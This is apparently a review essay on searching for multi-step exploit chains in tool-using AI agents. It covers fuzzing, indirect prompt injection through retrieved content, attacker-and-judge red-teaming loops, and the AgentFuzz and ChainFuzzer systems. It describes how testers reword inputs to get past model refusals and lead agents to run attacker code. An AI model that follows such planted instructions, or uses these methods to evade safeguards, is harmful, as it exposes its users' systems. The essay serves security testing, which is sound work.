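# Search-based discovery of multi-step exploit chains in tool-using agents

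## Tool-using agents, fuzzing and model-driven red teaming

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model carries out a task by calling tools, which are software functions that search the web, read and write files, query databases or run code. Because the tools act on real systems, security testers look for ways an outsider could make an agent do harm. Much of that harm takes several calls in a row, none alarming on its own. There are too many possible sequences to try by hand, so researchers automate the search. Some adapt fuzzing, which has found bugs in ordinary software since the early 1990s by running programs on huge numbers of generated inputs. Others use a second language model to invent attacks and revise the ones that fail.

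### How an agent uses tools

*ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues, 2026) splits an agent into a model, an orchestrator and a set of tools. Each tool has a name, a plain-language description and a schema that lists its arguments and their types. The orchestrator is ordinary software that sits between the model and the tools. It gives the model this information along with the user's request, and the model outputs a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. The orchestrator runs the function and returns the result to the model. This repeats until the model has no more calls to make and outputs its final answer.

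*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) divides the same loop into eight stages: perception, retrieval, reasoning, planning, action selection, execution, observation and reflection. Simple agents skip some of these, and an agent may repeat action selection, execution and observation many times within one plan. Memory sits outside the loop and can carry information from one session to the next.

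An agent's model picks each tool and fills in the arguments at run time, whereas the programmer of a conventional script fixes the order of the calls. The agent's sequence of calls can therefore change between runs even when the inputs are similar, so testers work from the trace, which records the calls made in one run and their arguments, results and errors.

### A harmful chain of reasonable steps

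*ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system for testing agents that combine tools, gives an example that uses only ordinary tools. A user asks an agent to find a patch for a bug. The agent searches the web, downloads one of the results, saves it as a file and runs it. The user would expect each of these steps, but nobody has checked what the file contains. If an attacker wrote it, the agent runs the attacker's code with whatever permissions the agent holds. A filter that looks at one call at a time would have little reason to block any of them.

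The search, download, save and run calls form a tool chain, a sequence of tool calls in which later calls use what earlier ones produced. An exploit chain is a tool chain that ends in a harmful effect an attacker can bring about. In security research, a source is where untrusted data enters, and a sink is an operation that is dangerous if such data reaches it. Here the download is the source and the run call is the sink.

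Data passes along this chain both directly and through a file. The search tool returns a web address, which the download tool takes as its argument. The agent then writes the downloaded content to a file and passes only the file's path to the run call. Someone who inspects that call sees a harmless-looking file name and no sign that the content came from the web. Wu and colleagues also list database records, retrieval indexes and caches as ways to carry data between calls. A record can sit in a database for a long time before another call reads it, so the source and the sink may fall in different runs, and neither trace alone shows the whole chain.

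The patch example works even if the model never reads any of the file. Attackers can also use indirect prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions hidden in data it reads. The attacker needs no access to the agent for this. The attacker capabilities that Shahriar and colleagues list include publishing content that the agent will retrieve and controlling a tool that it invokes. For a tester, the input therefore includes everything the tools return as well as the user's request.

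### The fuzzing loop

*The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) traces the word "fuzz" to 1990, when Miller and colleagues used it for a program that feeds a stream of random characters to another program. Fuzzing now usually means automated testing that runs many generated inputs and uses feedback to choose the next ones.

Take a program that displays PNG pictures. The tester starts with a folder of real PNG files. Each file is a seed, an input from which the fuzzer makes others, and the folder is the corpus, the set of inputs that the fuzzer keeps. The tester also compiles the program with small probes that record which branches of the code each run takes. From there the procedure is much the same in AFL++'s *Afl Fuzz Approach*, a page from the manual of a popular fuzzer, and in the pseudocode of Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Fuzz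 Testing*:

1. Choose a seed from the corpus.
2. Mutate it. The fuzzer flips some bits, adds a small number to a byte, deletes or copies a block, or splices two files together.
3. Run the program on the new file.
4. Measure coverage, which is how much of a system's code, states or behaviours the tests have reached.
5. If the new file took the program somewhere no earlier file had, add it to the corpus. Otherwise discard it.
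6. Apply the oracle, the rule that decides whether a run counts as a failure. The simplest oracle asks whether the program crashed.
7. Go back to step 1.

Minimisation, which cuts files and corpora down to size, happens both before and during this loop and again after a failure.

The method above works better than random guessing because it keeps files that reach new branches (step 5). Suppose the viewer misbehaves only when a four-byte field in the file holds one particular value. A random guess succeeds with probability 1/2³², or about one in four billion. Some fuzzers therefore split the comparison into four, one for each byte, with a branch after each. A file with the right first byte then reaches a new branch and joins the corpus, and the fuzzer can look for the second byte from there. As long as the mutations land on the right byte, each byte takes 256 guesses on average, so the whole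 field takes about a thousand. This gain depends entirely on the fuzzer being able to detect a partial match.

Klees and colleagues classify fuzzers by how much information they use about the program being tested. A black-box fuzzer uses only whether the program crashed, a grey-box fuzzer also uses partial information such as which branches the program took, and a white-box fuzzer analyzes the program's source or binary code, which takes more computation per run.

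Branch coverage is necessary but not sufficient for finding bugs, because a test can run a faulty line without triggering the fault. *Fuzzing with Agents?* (2026) acknowledges this limitation in its own measurements. Klees and colleagues warn that coverage and bugs may be only weakly correlated. Of the 32 fuzzing papers they examined, 14 used code coverage to judge how well a fuzzer worked, and only about a quarter counted bugs directly.

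### Sanitizers and minimisation

Crashes are a convenient oracle because the operating system already reports them, but many bugs do not cause a crash. Suppose a malformed picture makes the viewer write past the end of a buffer and overwrite a pointer. If the new value happens to be a valid memory address, the program may run to the end and produce a wrong result without the fuzzer detecting the error. A sanitizer is an automatic check that reports such violations while the program runs. AddressSanitizer, for instance, keeps a map of valid memory and consults it before each access. Manès and colleagues put its average slowdown at 73%. MemorySanitizer, which detects the use of uninitialised memory, adds roughly 150%. According to AFL++, some sanitizers cannot be used in the same build, so a tester who wants both of these has to run two versions of the program.

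Minimisation means cutting a corpus, or a single failing test, to the smallest version that keeps its effect. If 300 of a tester's 2,000 PNG files together reach every branch that the full set reaches, corpus minimisation keeps only those 300. *Human in the Loop for Fuzz Testing* (2026) describes the aim as a corpus that stays "compact yet behaviorally diverse", so that the fuzzer wastes less time on near-copies.

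Minimising a failing test helps the person who has to fix the bug. A fuzzer may produce a large image file that crashes a viewer, without showing which bytes matter. A minimiser removes a chunk of the file, runs the viewer again, and restores the chunk only if the crash disappears. Repeating this with smaller and smaller chunks may reduce the file to a header and one malformed field. Every trial needs another run, and each decision relies on the oracle giving the same result for the same file.

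A fuzzer tends to find the same bug over and over. Klees and colleagues found that 9 later patches to one program fixed the crashes from all 57,142 inputs that a coverage-based rule had classed as "unique".

### Directed fuzzing

The loop above rewards inputs that reach any new code, but a tester often cares about one place, such as the colour-table code that a developer changed yesterday. Directed fuzzing steers towards chosen locations. *The Progress, Challenges, and Perspectives of Directed Greybox Fuzzing* (2020) describes the usual mechanism, which favours inputs that get closer to the target over those that merely reach new code.

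In directed fuzzing, the user names the target code and the fuzzer computes each seed's distance from it. AFLGo, an influential directed fuzzer, calculates this distance using the call graph (which function calls which) and the control-flow graph (which block of code can follow which). It then gives nearer seeds more "energy", the number of mutants to make from a seed. In the picture viewer, a file that reaches the function just before the colour-table code would get more mutants than one that the viewer rejects at the header. *An Empirical Study on the Distance Metric in Guiding Directed Grey-box Fuzzing* (2024) describes the same cycle of choosing a seed, measuring its distance and assigning energy.

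For an agent, the natural target would be a sink, such as the tool that runs code, and ChainFuzzer starts from such sinks. It is hard to define "closer" to a sink when a language model decides which call comes next.

### Model-driven red teaming

Red teaming means probing a system for exploitable weaknesses. In model-driven red teaming, a language model invents and revises the attacks without a coverage measure. *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (2026) dates the approach to 2022, when Perez and colleagues had one language model attack another. They tried plain prompting, supervised learning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

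*Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (2026) describes one round of such a loop. A goal generator proposes G harmful goals, and the attacker, a language model, writes K candidate attacks for each goal. The system sends each attack to the target, and a scorer rates how far the target's response complied with the goal. The system then selects among the attempts and removes duplicates. Training compares attempts at the same goal and pushes the attacker towards those that did better. The updated attacker starts the next round.

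Other systems leave the attacker's weights fixed. Many let the attacker read the target's response and revise its attack text. *AutoRISE* (2026) has an agent rewrite the program that generates the attacks, using diagnoses from three judges from different model families.

These methods usually get their feedback from a judge, a second model that reads the target's response and scores how far the attack succeeded. Some scorers are simple rules, such as a check for whether the target refused a request, but a model normally does the grading when the outcome is a matter of degree or policy.

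A judge's score can guide the search because it can rank an attack that half worked above one that failed outright. A coverage measure doesn't account for harm, but it helps show what the search has left untried, which the score does not. The score therefore rewards an attacker model for repeating one productive trick with small variations. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) counters this tendency by including a penalty for lack of diversity in the attacker's reward, but it doesn't measure how much remains untried.

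A failed campaign is also hard to interpret, because the target may be robust or the attacker may be weak or unwilling. *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* reports a case of unwillingness, in which a model can accurately diagnose why an attack on it failed but still decline to turn that diagnosis into a stronger attack. A fuzzing campaign that finds nothing at least produces a coverage figure, although the value of that figure is uncertain.

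A language model can write a believable email or a sensible multi-step task on the first attempt, whereas a mutator's random edits to English text mostly produce gibberish.

This is a good reason to combine the two, and many systems do. Some later red-teaming methods use mutation, as fuzzers do, while others branch and prune like a tree search or keep a deliberately varied collection of attacks. *X-AgentRed* (2026) picks sequences of services from an explicit graph of tool dependencies, turns them into scenarios, and uses execution feedback to vary the paths that worked and repair the steps that blocked. Fuzzing systems also borrow from model-driven red teaming. Ananto and colleagues use a language model to interpret tool descriptions and write the first seeds, but use conventional software to mutate the seeds and judge the results. Fuzzing and model-driven red teaming are therefore the ends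 of a range, and a system's place on it depends mostly on what feedback it uses to choose the next attempt.

### What fuzzing relies on

Fuzzing suits ordinary software because such software usually takes little compute to run, behaves repeatably, provides a visible measure of progress and fails unambiguously. It is far from clear that agents have any of these properties, and the experiments on agents test each one.

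The AFL++ manual recommends a speed above 500 runs per second and says that below 100 the job will probably take very long. Its sample status screen shows 27.4 million runs after about eight and a half hours, and it says to expect most jobs to take days or weeks. A sample log in Chromium's *efficient fuzzer* guide shows 19,346 runs per second. An agent must call its model before every tool call, so the patch example takes at least four model calls. That example also leaves behind a file that the tester must remove before the next run.

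Randomness in the target is a bigger problem for fuzzing than randomness in the fuzzer, which can be handled by repeating the campaign. Klees and colleagues compared two fuzzers, AFL and AFLFast, on a small utility. One run of AFL found just over 1,200 crashing inputs and one run of AFLFast found around 800, but the medians over 30 runs were 400 for AFL and about 1,250 for AFLFast. When the target itself behaves randomly, the fuzzer cannot distinguish new behaviour caused by a mutation from new behaviour caused by chance. LLVM's *libFuzzer* documentation therefore asks for test targets that are "as deterministic as possible".

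Fuzzers can tolerate some nondeterminism. AFL++ measures stability, the share of branches that behave identically when the same input runs again. Its developers consider stability above 90% usually fine and report that fuzzers can still find bugs above 20%. Those percentages describe branches in code, so they can't be applied directly to a language model. Wu and colleagues call an agent "not a deterministic executor" because a small change in the prompt can lead to a different plan, tool or set of arguments. Replaying a finding from a clean start to see whether it still works may therefore yield a success rate instead of the yes or no a conventional fuzzer would get.

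A fuzzer testing a picture viewer can measure progress by the new code branches it reaches. Branch coverage of an agent's orchestrator reveals little about the agent's important decisions, because those happen inside the model and the orchestrator runs much the same code whatever the model decides. Testers need a substitute measure, such as which tools the agent has called and in what order. They also need a state signature, the summary a search uses to decide whether two agent states count as the same. If the signature includes the exact wording of every message, nearly every run looks new and the corpus fills with near-copies. If it includes only the name of the last tool, the search treats running the user's own script the same as running a stranger's.

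A crash is an unambiguous failure, but when an agent does harm, the tool it calls often returns a normal value. Ananto and colleagues give the example of a file tool that reads outside its assigned folder and reports success, which is why they build checks on the meaning of a tool's arguments. Whether a chain counts as an attack may also depend on where the data came from and what the user wanted. A finding, which is any run that triggers a check, is therefore different from a verified attack, for which someone has confirmed both the harmful cause and the harmful effect. For example, a check that triggers whenever an agent runs a downloaded file would flag both an attacker's script and a genuine patch.

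## Theory: how large the search is and what it can miss

An agent with 50 tools can choose any of them at each step. That gives 50 sequences of one call, 2,500 of two, 125,000 of three and 6,250,000 of four, or about 6.4 million in total. Allowing a fifth call would add 312.5 million.

These figures count only tool names. If each tool also had ten possible arguments that mattered, such as ten different files to open, each step would have 500 options and there would be about 63 billion sequences of up to four calls.

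At 500 runs per second, the speed that the AFL++ manual recommends, a conventional fuzzer would get through 6.4 million runs in under four hours. At ten seconds per run, the same number of runs on an agent would take two years. To test a particular sequence of calls, the tester also has to find a request, or a piece of planted text, that leads the agent's model to make those calls in that order, because the model chooses the calls.

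### Dependencies between tools

Most of these sequences could never be exploit chains, because nothing useful passes from one call to the next. In the patch example, the download tool can use output from the search tool but not from a calculator, so a tester can drop every sequence that relies on the calculator for the download tool's input.

An exploit chain also has to end at a sink, so the tester can start from the sinks and work backwards. Suppose that 10 of the 50 tools are sinks and that each tool can take its input from three others. There are then 10 chains of one call, 30 of two, 90 of three and 270 of four, so the tester has 400 chains to check instead of the 6.4 million sequences. ChainFuzzer works this way, and Wu and colleagues report about 119 candidate chains per application, with an average of 50 tools in each.

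The whole saving comes from the rules that decide which tools can feed which. When the rules include a false link, the search wastes some runs. Missing a real link is worse, because the search then skips every chain that uses it, and nothing later in the test will show that those chains were skipped. If the rules find 90% of the real links and miss the rest at random, a four-call chain, which has three links, stays in the search with probability 0.9³, or 73%, and an eight-call chain with probability 0.9⁷, or 48%. The search is therefore most likely to miss long chains, which are also the hardest to find by hand.

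ChainFuzzer links two tools if one returns a field that matches a parameter of the other, or if one can store data that the other can later read or run. Wu and colleagues made these rules deliberately broad, and a language model then discards chains that no plausible task would need, such as summarising a document and then creating a database index. This filter can discard chains that an attacker could use, because instructions hidden in the document could make the agent create the index even though few users would ask for it.

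Field matching can also miss chains that use indirect prompt injection. Text that an agent reads stays in its model's context, so a tool that returns outside text can influence almost any later call, even if none of its returned fields fit that call's parameters. Most of the pruning could therefore discard working exploit chains.

Wu and colleagues checked 200 of their extracted chains by hand and found most correct. The check shows how many of the links they kept are real, but not how many real links they missed. Measuring that would require a complete list of the dependencies in at least one application, which they don't report.

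### Repeated runs

Even when the chain is right, the agent may not follow it every time. If an attack works in a fraction p of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing it work at least once in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For an attack that works 5% of the time, ten runs give a 40% chance, and a 95% chance takes 59 runs. The number of runs needed for a 95% chance is about 3/p when p is small, so an attack that works 1% of the time needs about 300.

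Running each of the 119 candidate chains 59 times takes about 7,000 runs, or 20 hours at ten seconds per run. Testing all 6.4 million sequences the same way would take about 120 years.

The same arithmetic limits what a tester can conclude from a clean result. After 59 failures in a row, a tester can be 95% confident that the attack works in less than about 5% of runs. An attack that works 1% of the time would still go undetected in 55% of such tests, and that success rate may be enough for an attacker who can send a thousand emails.

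Testers also use repetition to decide whether a prompt is reliable. ChainFuzzer accepts a prompt once the agent has followed the intended chain in five consecutive runs. A prompt that works 80% of the time has only a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of passing this test on the first attempt, so the rule initially rejects many useful prompts.

ChainFuzzer then revises the prompt and tries again, which makes it more likely to accept an unreliable prompt. A prompt that works half the time has a 3% chance of passing all five trials. If the system tries 20 such prompts, the chance that at least one passes is 47%. With 95% confidence, five successes in a row rule out only success rates below 55%. Usefully, Wu and colleagues also measured how often the agent followed the chain over ten runs.

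### Testing as species discovery

The calculations so far apply to a chain the tester already has in mind. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) borrows a method from ecology to estimate what nobody has found yet. An ecologist who traps insects in a rainforest won't catch every species, but the number of species caught only once is a good indication of how many are still missing. In *STADS*, each test input corresponds to an insect, and its species is whatever the tester has chosen to count, such as the path the input takes through a program.

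The main tool is the Good–Turing estimate, which gives the chance that the next find is of a new kind. It divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of finds. If a tester has 200 finds and 6 kinds have appeared exactly once, that chance is about 6/200, or 3%.

To see why, suppose the 200 finds arrived in random order, so each was equally likely to come last. The last find was new only if no other find was of the same kind, which is true of 6 of the 200. It therefore had a 3% chance of being new, and the next find has about the same chance or a slightly lower one.

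This 3% is a share of finds, not of runs. If the 200 finds came from 10,000 runs, the chance that the next run produces a new kind is only 6/10,000, or 0.06%. The estimate also does not show how many kinds are missing, since one kind could account for 3% of finds or 300 kinds could account for 0.01% each. Ecologists estimate that number with other formulas, such as Chao1, which squares the number of kinds seen once and divides by twice the number seen twice. If three kinds had appeared twice in this example, Chao1 would give 36/6, or six missing kinds. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which applies these ideas to deployed machine-learning systems, describes Chao's estimate as a lower bound.

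Böhme tried this on a week-long run of the fuzzer AFL against libjpeg-turbo, a library that reads images. After 12 hours, AFL had generated 63.6 million inputs and 447 paths had appeared exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next input would reveal a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours, it was 0.8 in a million. No input had crashed the program, so any crash would have been a new discovery, and the same figure served as an upper estimate of the chance that the next input would cause one.

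The estimates of the total number of paths were less steady. Böhme's figures imply an estimated total of about 6,400 after 12 hours and about 5,200 after 24 hours. AFL had found 5,392 paths by the end of the week, so the 24-hour estimate was too low.

Agent testers would have far less data than this. Böhme cites a proof that the mean squared error of the Good–Turing estimate is less than 1/n. For 200 finds, that puts the typical error at no more than 7 percentage points, which is little comfort when the estimate itself is 3%. A stricter guarantee, which *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) takes from McAllester and Ortiz, bounds the error by

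1/N + 2.42 √(ln(4/γ)/N)

with probability at least 1 − γ, where N is the number of observations. With 200 finds and 95% confidence, the bound is 36 percentage points. Getting it down to one point would take about 257,000 finds. This is a worst case and real errors are usually much smaller, but a tester who quotes "3%" from 200 finds shouldn't attach much weight to the figure.

Forecasts further ahead are even less reliable. A related formula, the Good–Toulmin estimator, predicts how many new kinds a larger sample would contain. According to *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (2026), it performs well until the sample has doubled but can become unstable after that.

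### Where the assumptions strain

*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes the method as independent of the programming language, the testing objective and the way the tester generates inputs, so it is not limited to conventional programs. But it assumes that each kind's probability of turning up stays constant throughout the campaign, and that the same input always produces the same kind.

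An agent breaks the second assumption. Böhme handles this problem in multithreaded programs by counting the order in which threads run as part of the input. A tester could likewise count the model's random choices as part of the input, as long as every run starts from the same clean state. If one run leaves a file behind and the next run reads it, the two are no longer independent.

The estimate also depends on what counts as a kind. For the same agent and the same 200 finds, it is 100% if the state signature is so detailed that every find is unique, and zero if the signature is so coarse that the finds fall into five kinds, each seen many times.

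A different problem arises when one run can reveal many new elements at once. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) give the example of a program with a long, rarely used branch. On the hundredth run, an input enters that branch for the first time, and the number of code elements seen only once jumps from 4 to 1,021. This raises the Good–Turing estimate from 0.04 to 10.21, which can't be a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain at least one element seen only once. There are three such runs, which gives an estimate of 0.03. On eight real programs, the median error of their estimator was one-fifth that of Good–Turing. Counting pairs of consecutive tool calls in an agent would lead to the same problem, because a single unfamiliar run of eight calls can add seven new pairs.

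The assumption of fixed probabilities is harder to defend, because a coverage-guided fuzzer's corpus changes with every discovery. The chance of finding a given error rises as the campaign goes on, an effect that *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) calls adaptive bias. An estimate from early data can therefore be too low. In Böhme's libjpeg-turbo campaign, AFL had covered 70.5% of the program's statements after ten minutes. The forecast for five minutes later was 71.7%, but the actual figure was 83.3%.

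Böhme argues that the bias fades because discoveries become rarer and the probabilities change less. His estimates improved with time in 8.2 months of fuzzing on six programs. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) are less sure. In *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, they cite evaluations in which such estimators systematically underestimated how much code a fuzzer could reach, and they note that adaptive bias might level off or even grow again. One proposed rule is to trust the estimate as soon as the number of elements seen exactly once equals the number seen exactly twice. They have published a plan to test that rule against purely random fuzzing and on artificial programs whose reachable code they know in advance.

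Model-driven red teaming adapts too. Suppose an attacker model follows the 200 finds with 200 variants of a trick it has already used. Six kinds have still appeared exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next find is a new kind drops from 3% (6/200) to 1.5% (6/400), even though the extra runs tried nothing new. The lower estimate may be fair for that attacker, but a different attacker could do much better against the same agent.

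### The cost of each new discovery

In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) studied what a tester gains from more computing power, using more than four CPU-years of fuzzing on almost 300 open-source programs. Finding the same vulnerabilities twice as fast took twice as many machines. Finding additional vulnerabilities in the same time took far more machines, because each new one required multiplying their number again.

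Because the probabilities are spread so unevenly, finding one more kind of attack can take ten times as many runs. Suppose a search hits four kinds of attack once in 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 runs. By the 3/p approximation, a 95% chance of finding each takes 30, 300, 3,000 and 30,000 runs. At ten seconds per run, the easiest takes five minutes and the hardest three and a half days. A fifth kind, ten times rarer again, would take 35 days, or three and a half days with ten times as many machines at ten times the cost.

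Böhme and Falk simulated hundreds of machines by rescaling time, so that six hours on one machine counted as 45 minutes on eight. This assumes that the machines share every discovery instantly, so real machines would do worse. Under this assumption, 512 machines would find in under a minute the known vulnerabilities that one machine took five hours and 40 minutes to find. Adding machines is therefore an efficient way to speed up checks that old attacks no longer work, but not the search for unknown ones.

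The pattern isn't perfectly regular. For three of six programs tested with AFL, even exponential growth in machines did not produce a steady gain in new inputs worth keeping. Another measure of coverage jumped unexpectedly during a long campaign on the library libxml2. A flat curve can therefore be misleading. This matters for agents too, because Bhatt, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Large Empirical Case Study*, saw the number of attack types level off at four.

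The result also applies to one fuzzer at a time. A search that starts from sinks, or an attacker model that writes convincing emails, has different probabilities of finding each chain and may quickly find some that random mutation would almost never hit. Böhme and Falk studied conventional programs, so their data don't measure how steeply the search effort rises for agents.

### Unseen and unreachable chains

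The chains a search has missed are either unseen, if it could still produce them, or unreachable, if that search will never produce them however long it runs. Statistical estimates cover only the unseen ones. Böhme restricts every claim in his framework to inputs the fuzzer can generate, and compares this limit to a net that can't trap species smaller than its mesh.

Suppose an agent has 20 kinds of exploit chain, and 8 of them depend on a database record that the attacker planted in an earlier session. The tester resets the database before every run so that the runs are independent and the statistics are valid. The reset also removes any planted record, so the search cannot reach those 8 kinds. After enough runs, it has found each of the other 12 several times. No kind has appeared only once, so the Good–Turing estimate is zero even though 40% of the kinds are missing.

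A missing dependency link or any cap on chain length has the same effect. Bhatt and colleagues limited their search to a depth of six, so their results contain no evidence about longer chains.

The oracle can miss a chain that the search produces. ChainFuzzer looks for five types of dangerous operation: shell commands, code execution, network requests, template rendering and database queries. A chain that deletes a user's files through an ordinary file function matches none of these, so it goes unrecorded however often the search produces it. More runs will eventually find the chains that the search can produce and the oracle can recognize, but to find the others, the tester has to change the search or the oracle.

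### Estimators in studies of agents

No published study of attacks on agents appears to use Good–Turing or a similar estimator to work out how many exploit chains it missed. Bhatt and colleagues, for example, judge saturation from the flattening of their curve.

In related work, *Blind-Spot Mass* estimates how much of a system's operating conditions its data did not cover, and *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses a smoothed version of Good–Turing to estimate how much of a language model's knowledge has not yet appeared in its outputs.

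*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) is the closest work on agents, though it counts ordinary actions instead of attacks. It uses capture–recapture, which uses the overlap between lists to estimate how many items are missing from all of them. If one log contains 80 actions, another contains 60 and they share 48, the estimated total is 80 × 60/48, or 100. The two logs hold 92 different actions between them, so about 8 went unrecorded. This works only if an action's absence from one log makes it no more or less likely to be absent from the other.

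Theodoro tested a version of this on a live system in which logging components kept failing. The 95% interval contained the true count in 269 of 277 runs. He excluded another 23 runs because of problems with their records, and if those count as failures, the result no longer clearly meets his 90% target. Theodoro also cites earlier work that used capture–recapture to estimate how complete a language-model security audit was, but that work counted kinds of finding, not chains of calls.

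His other experiments, which simulated the losses, show that such an estimate can be wrong without the interval widening much. When the logs lost a fifth more of the actions that left no trace in the system's final state, the interval was barely wider than before but contained the true count only 19% of the time. In another experiment, the agent could run a whole script through a single call, which the logs recorded as one action. The interval then contained the true count 76% of the time with one model and 20% with another.

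## Experiments that search backwards from dangerous operations

Searching backwards from dangerous operations, called sinks, can cut millions of possible call sequences to a few hundred. The tester must be able to read the agent's code to find the sinks. Many popular agents are open source, and two experiments have adapted directed fuzzing to them. AgentFuzz looks for a single request that reaches one sink, and ChainFuzzer looks for whole tool chains.

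### AgentFuzz's three phases

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Make Agent Defeat Agent*, built AgentFuzz to find taint-style vulnerabilities in agents, which let tainted data (data an attacker may control) reach a sink without an adequate check. One agent they tested had a document-search tool that ran part of its argument as Python code whenever the argument contained a certain keyword. Anyone who could get the agent to call this tool with the right text could run code on the agent's server.

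A conventional directed fuzzer would have trouble finding this flaw. It mutates bytes, which is a poor way to vary a request written in English, and it prioritizes inputs by their distance to the target in a call graph that is missing many calls. The agent in the example looks up its tool by the name the model returned, so the code contains no direct call from the request handler to the search tool. Python programs often make indirect calls like this, and agents depend on them.

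In its first phase, AgentFuzz searches the agent's code for calls to a fixed list of dangerous functions, called sinks, then follows the callers of each one backwards until it can find no more. This produces a call chain, which is a list of class and method names that ends at the sink. (It differs from a tool chain, which is a sequence of tools that the model chooses.) Developers usually name a tool after what it does, so a language model can infer the tool's purpose from these names and write an English request, called a seed, that should make the agent use it. AgentFuzz writes one seed for each call chain.

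The second phase runs the seeds on the agent, records which methods ran, scores each seed and picks the one with the highest score.

In the third phase, AgentFuzz changes the chosen seed with one of two mutators, and a language model selects which one. The functionality mutator uses the results of earlier rewrites to reword the request so that the agent is more likely to pick the right tool. The argument mutator is for runs in which the agent picked the right tool but the run failed a condition in the code, as with the missing keyword in the search example. For the first failed condition, it uses a constraint solver, a program that finds values to satisfy logical conditions, to compute an argument that would pass. It then looks for the words in the request that became the old argument and replaces them.

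Once a request reaches the sink, AgentFuzz inserts a harmless test value and checks whether that value also reaches the sink. It gives up on a sink after five minutes.

### How AgentFuzz scores a seed

The score of a seed is

F = 0.5 S + 0.5 D − P

S is a semantic score from 0 to 10 that a language model assigns by comparing the names of the methods that ran with the names in the call chain. D is 1/x, where x is the shortest distance to the sink in the control-flow graph from any method that ran. If the graph has no route, D is zero. P is a penalty that stops the search from getting stuck. It equals 0.2 for each time AgentFuzz has already picked this seed, plus 0.1 for each time it has picked any seed for the same call chain.

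Liu and colleagues added the semantic score because distance alone can't separate some seeds. Suppose one request makes the agent run an ordinary document search and another a web search. Both may be equally far from the sink in the graph, but the document search is much closer in meaning to the vulnerable tool, so a small change to the request's wording might be enough to reach that tool.

With these weights, the semantic score dominates. At a distance of one step, the distance term adds 0.5, the same as one point on the 10-point semantic scale. Suppose seeds A and B are for the same call chain. A has a semantic score of 9 and comes within two steps of the sink, while B has a semantic score of 6 and no known route. A starts with a total score of 4.75 and B with 3. Each time AgentFuzz picks A, A loses 0.3 and B loses 0.1, so B overtakes A after nine picks.

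The ablations, in which Liu and colleagues switched off one part of the system at a time, also suggest that distance matters little. The full system found 34 flaws, compared with 26 when it selected seeds at random and 27 when distance was its only guide. Distance, the usual signal in directed fuzzing, therefore added one flaw over random selection, which could easily be chance.

Another variant had no mutators and relied only on the initial seeds, but still found 25 flaws. When Liu and colleagues kept the mutators and replaced the initial seeds with stock ones from existing scanners, the system found only 19. AgentFuzz thus finds most flaws by reading the code and having a language model write a sensible first request. The fuzzing loop contributes about a quarter of the findings, presumably the harder ones to reach.

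### What AgentFuzz found and missed

Liu and colleagues tested 20 open-source agents that offer a web service, each with more than 1,000 GitHub stars, a rough measure of popularity. The agents' code contained 828 calls to functions on the sink list. AgentFuzz reported 34 flaws in 14 of the agents, and the researchers confirmed by hand that all of them were exploitable. At publication, 23 had CVE identifiers, which are assigned to publicly disclosed vulnerabilities. For 14 of the 34 flaws, the researchers first had to get past the model's refusals or the developers' instructions to it. The researchers observe that developers often rely on such instructions where a check in the code would be safer.

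The baseline was LLMSmith, an earlier tool that reports a vulnerability wherever it finds a route in the code from a user's input to a sink. It found 10 of the flaws that AgentFuzz found and raised 332 false alarms, whereas AgentFuzz raised none. Some of the routes behind the false alarms didn't exist, some carried data that no user could control, and developers had secured others with working checks. This is good evidence for running the agent, which exposes all three kinds of error.

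The comparison of flaws found is less convincing. LLMSmith missed 25 flaws, 16 of them at functions that aren't on its list of three sinks. A longer list might have closed much of the gap without any fuzzing.

AgentFuzz's reported recall, the share of real flaws that it found, is 97%. Liu and colleagues calculated this from a list of 35 known flaws, 34 of which AgentFuzz had found itself, so it is almost no use for estimating how many flaws nobody found. Their review of a random sample of 83 sink calls that AgentFuzz had passed as safe is more useful. The user couldn't control the data in 78 of them, 4 had strict checks, and 1 was a real flaw. If the same rate holds for all of the roughly 790 calls that AgentFuzz passed, it missed about ten flaws and its recall is closer to 77%. This estimate rests on a single flaw, though, so the number missed could plausibly be anywhere from almost none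 to about 50.

In the missed flaw, the agent stored text from one message and passed it to the sink only during a later message in the same chat. AgentFuzz tests one request at a time, so it can't trigger an attack that needs two. It also tests only for attacks by the user, not for those that an outsider might plant in web pages, emails or other content.

### ChainFuzzer's stages

ChainFuzzer covers both of these cases, at least in part. Wu and colleagues use the same list of dangerous functions as AgentFuzz but apply it to tools. A tool counts as a sink tool only if its inputs can influence the argument of a dangerous call, so a tool that always runs a fixed command doesn't qualify.

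Wu and colleagues found 199 sink tools among the 998 tools in 20 open-source applications. They worked backwards from these and discarded the implausible chains, which left 2,388 candidate chains, an average of 12 per sink tool.

The next stage tries to get the agent to follow each chain. A language model writes a step-by-step request telling the agent which tools to use and in what order. ChainFuzzer runs the request and compares the trace with the intended chain. In the patch example, the trace might show that the agent tried to run a file it had never saved. ChainFuzzer would then add the constraint that the file must exist before the run call, and edit the request to include the missing step. Other common problems are an argument in the wrong format, a tool that waits for the user's permission, and an agent that goes through a different tool than intended. ChainFuzzer keeps its edits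 close to the point of failure to avoid breaking steps that already work.

ChainFuzzer then identifies where an attacker's data could enter. If the first tool takes text from the user, ChainFuzzer puts the test input in the user's request. If the chain reads outside content, it puts the test input in a web page, file or database record. It tests both routes when both are plausible. If the agent's model blocks a test input, ChainFuzzer changes the input's form and tries again.

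The last step is the oracle, which is stricter for some operations than for others. For code execution, database queries and templates, the test input has to reach the sink and produce a visible effect. For network requests, the agent has to contact an internal address that outsiders shouldn't be able to reach. For shell commands, the command function only has to receive an argument that the test input influenced.

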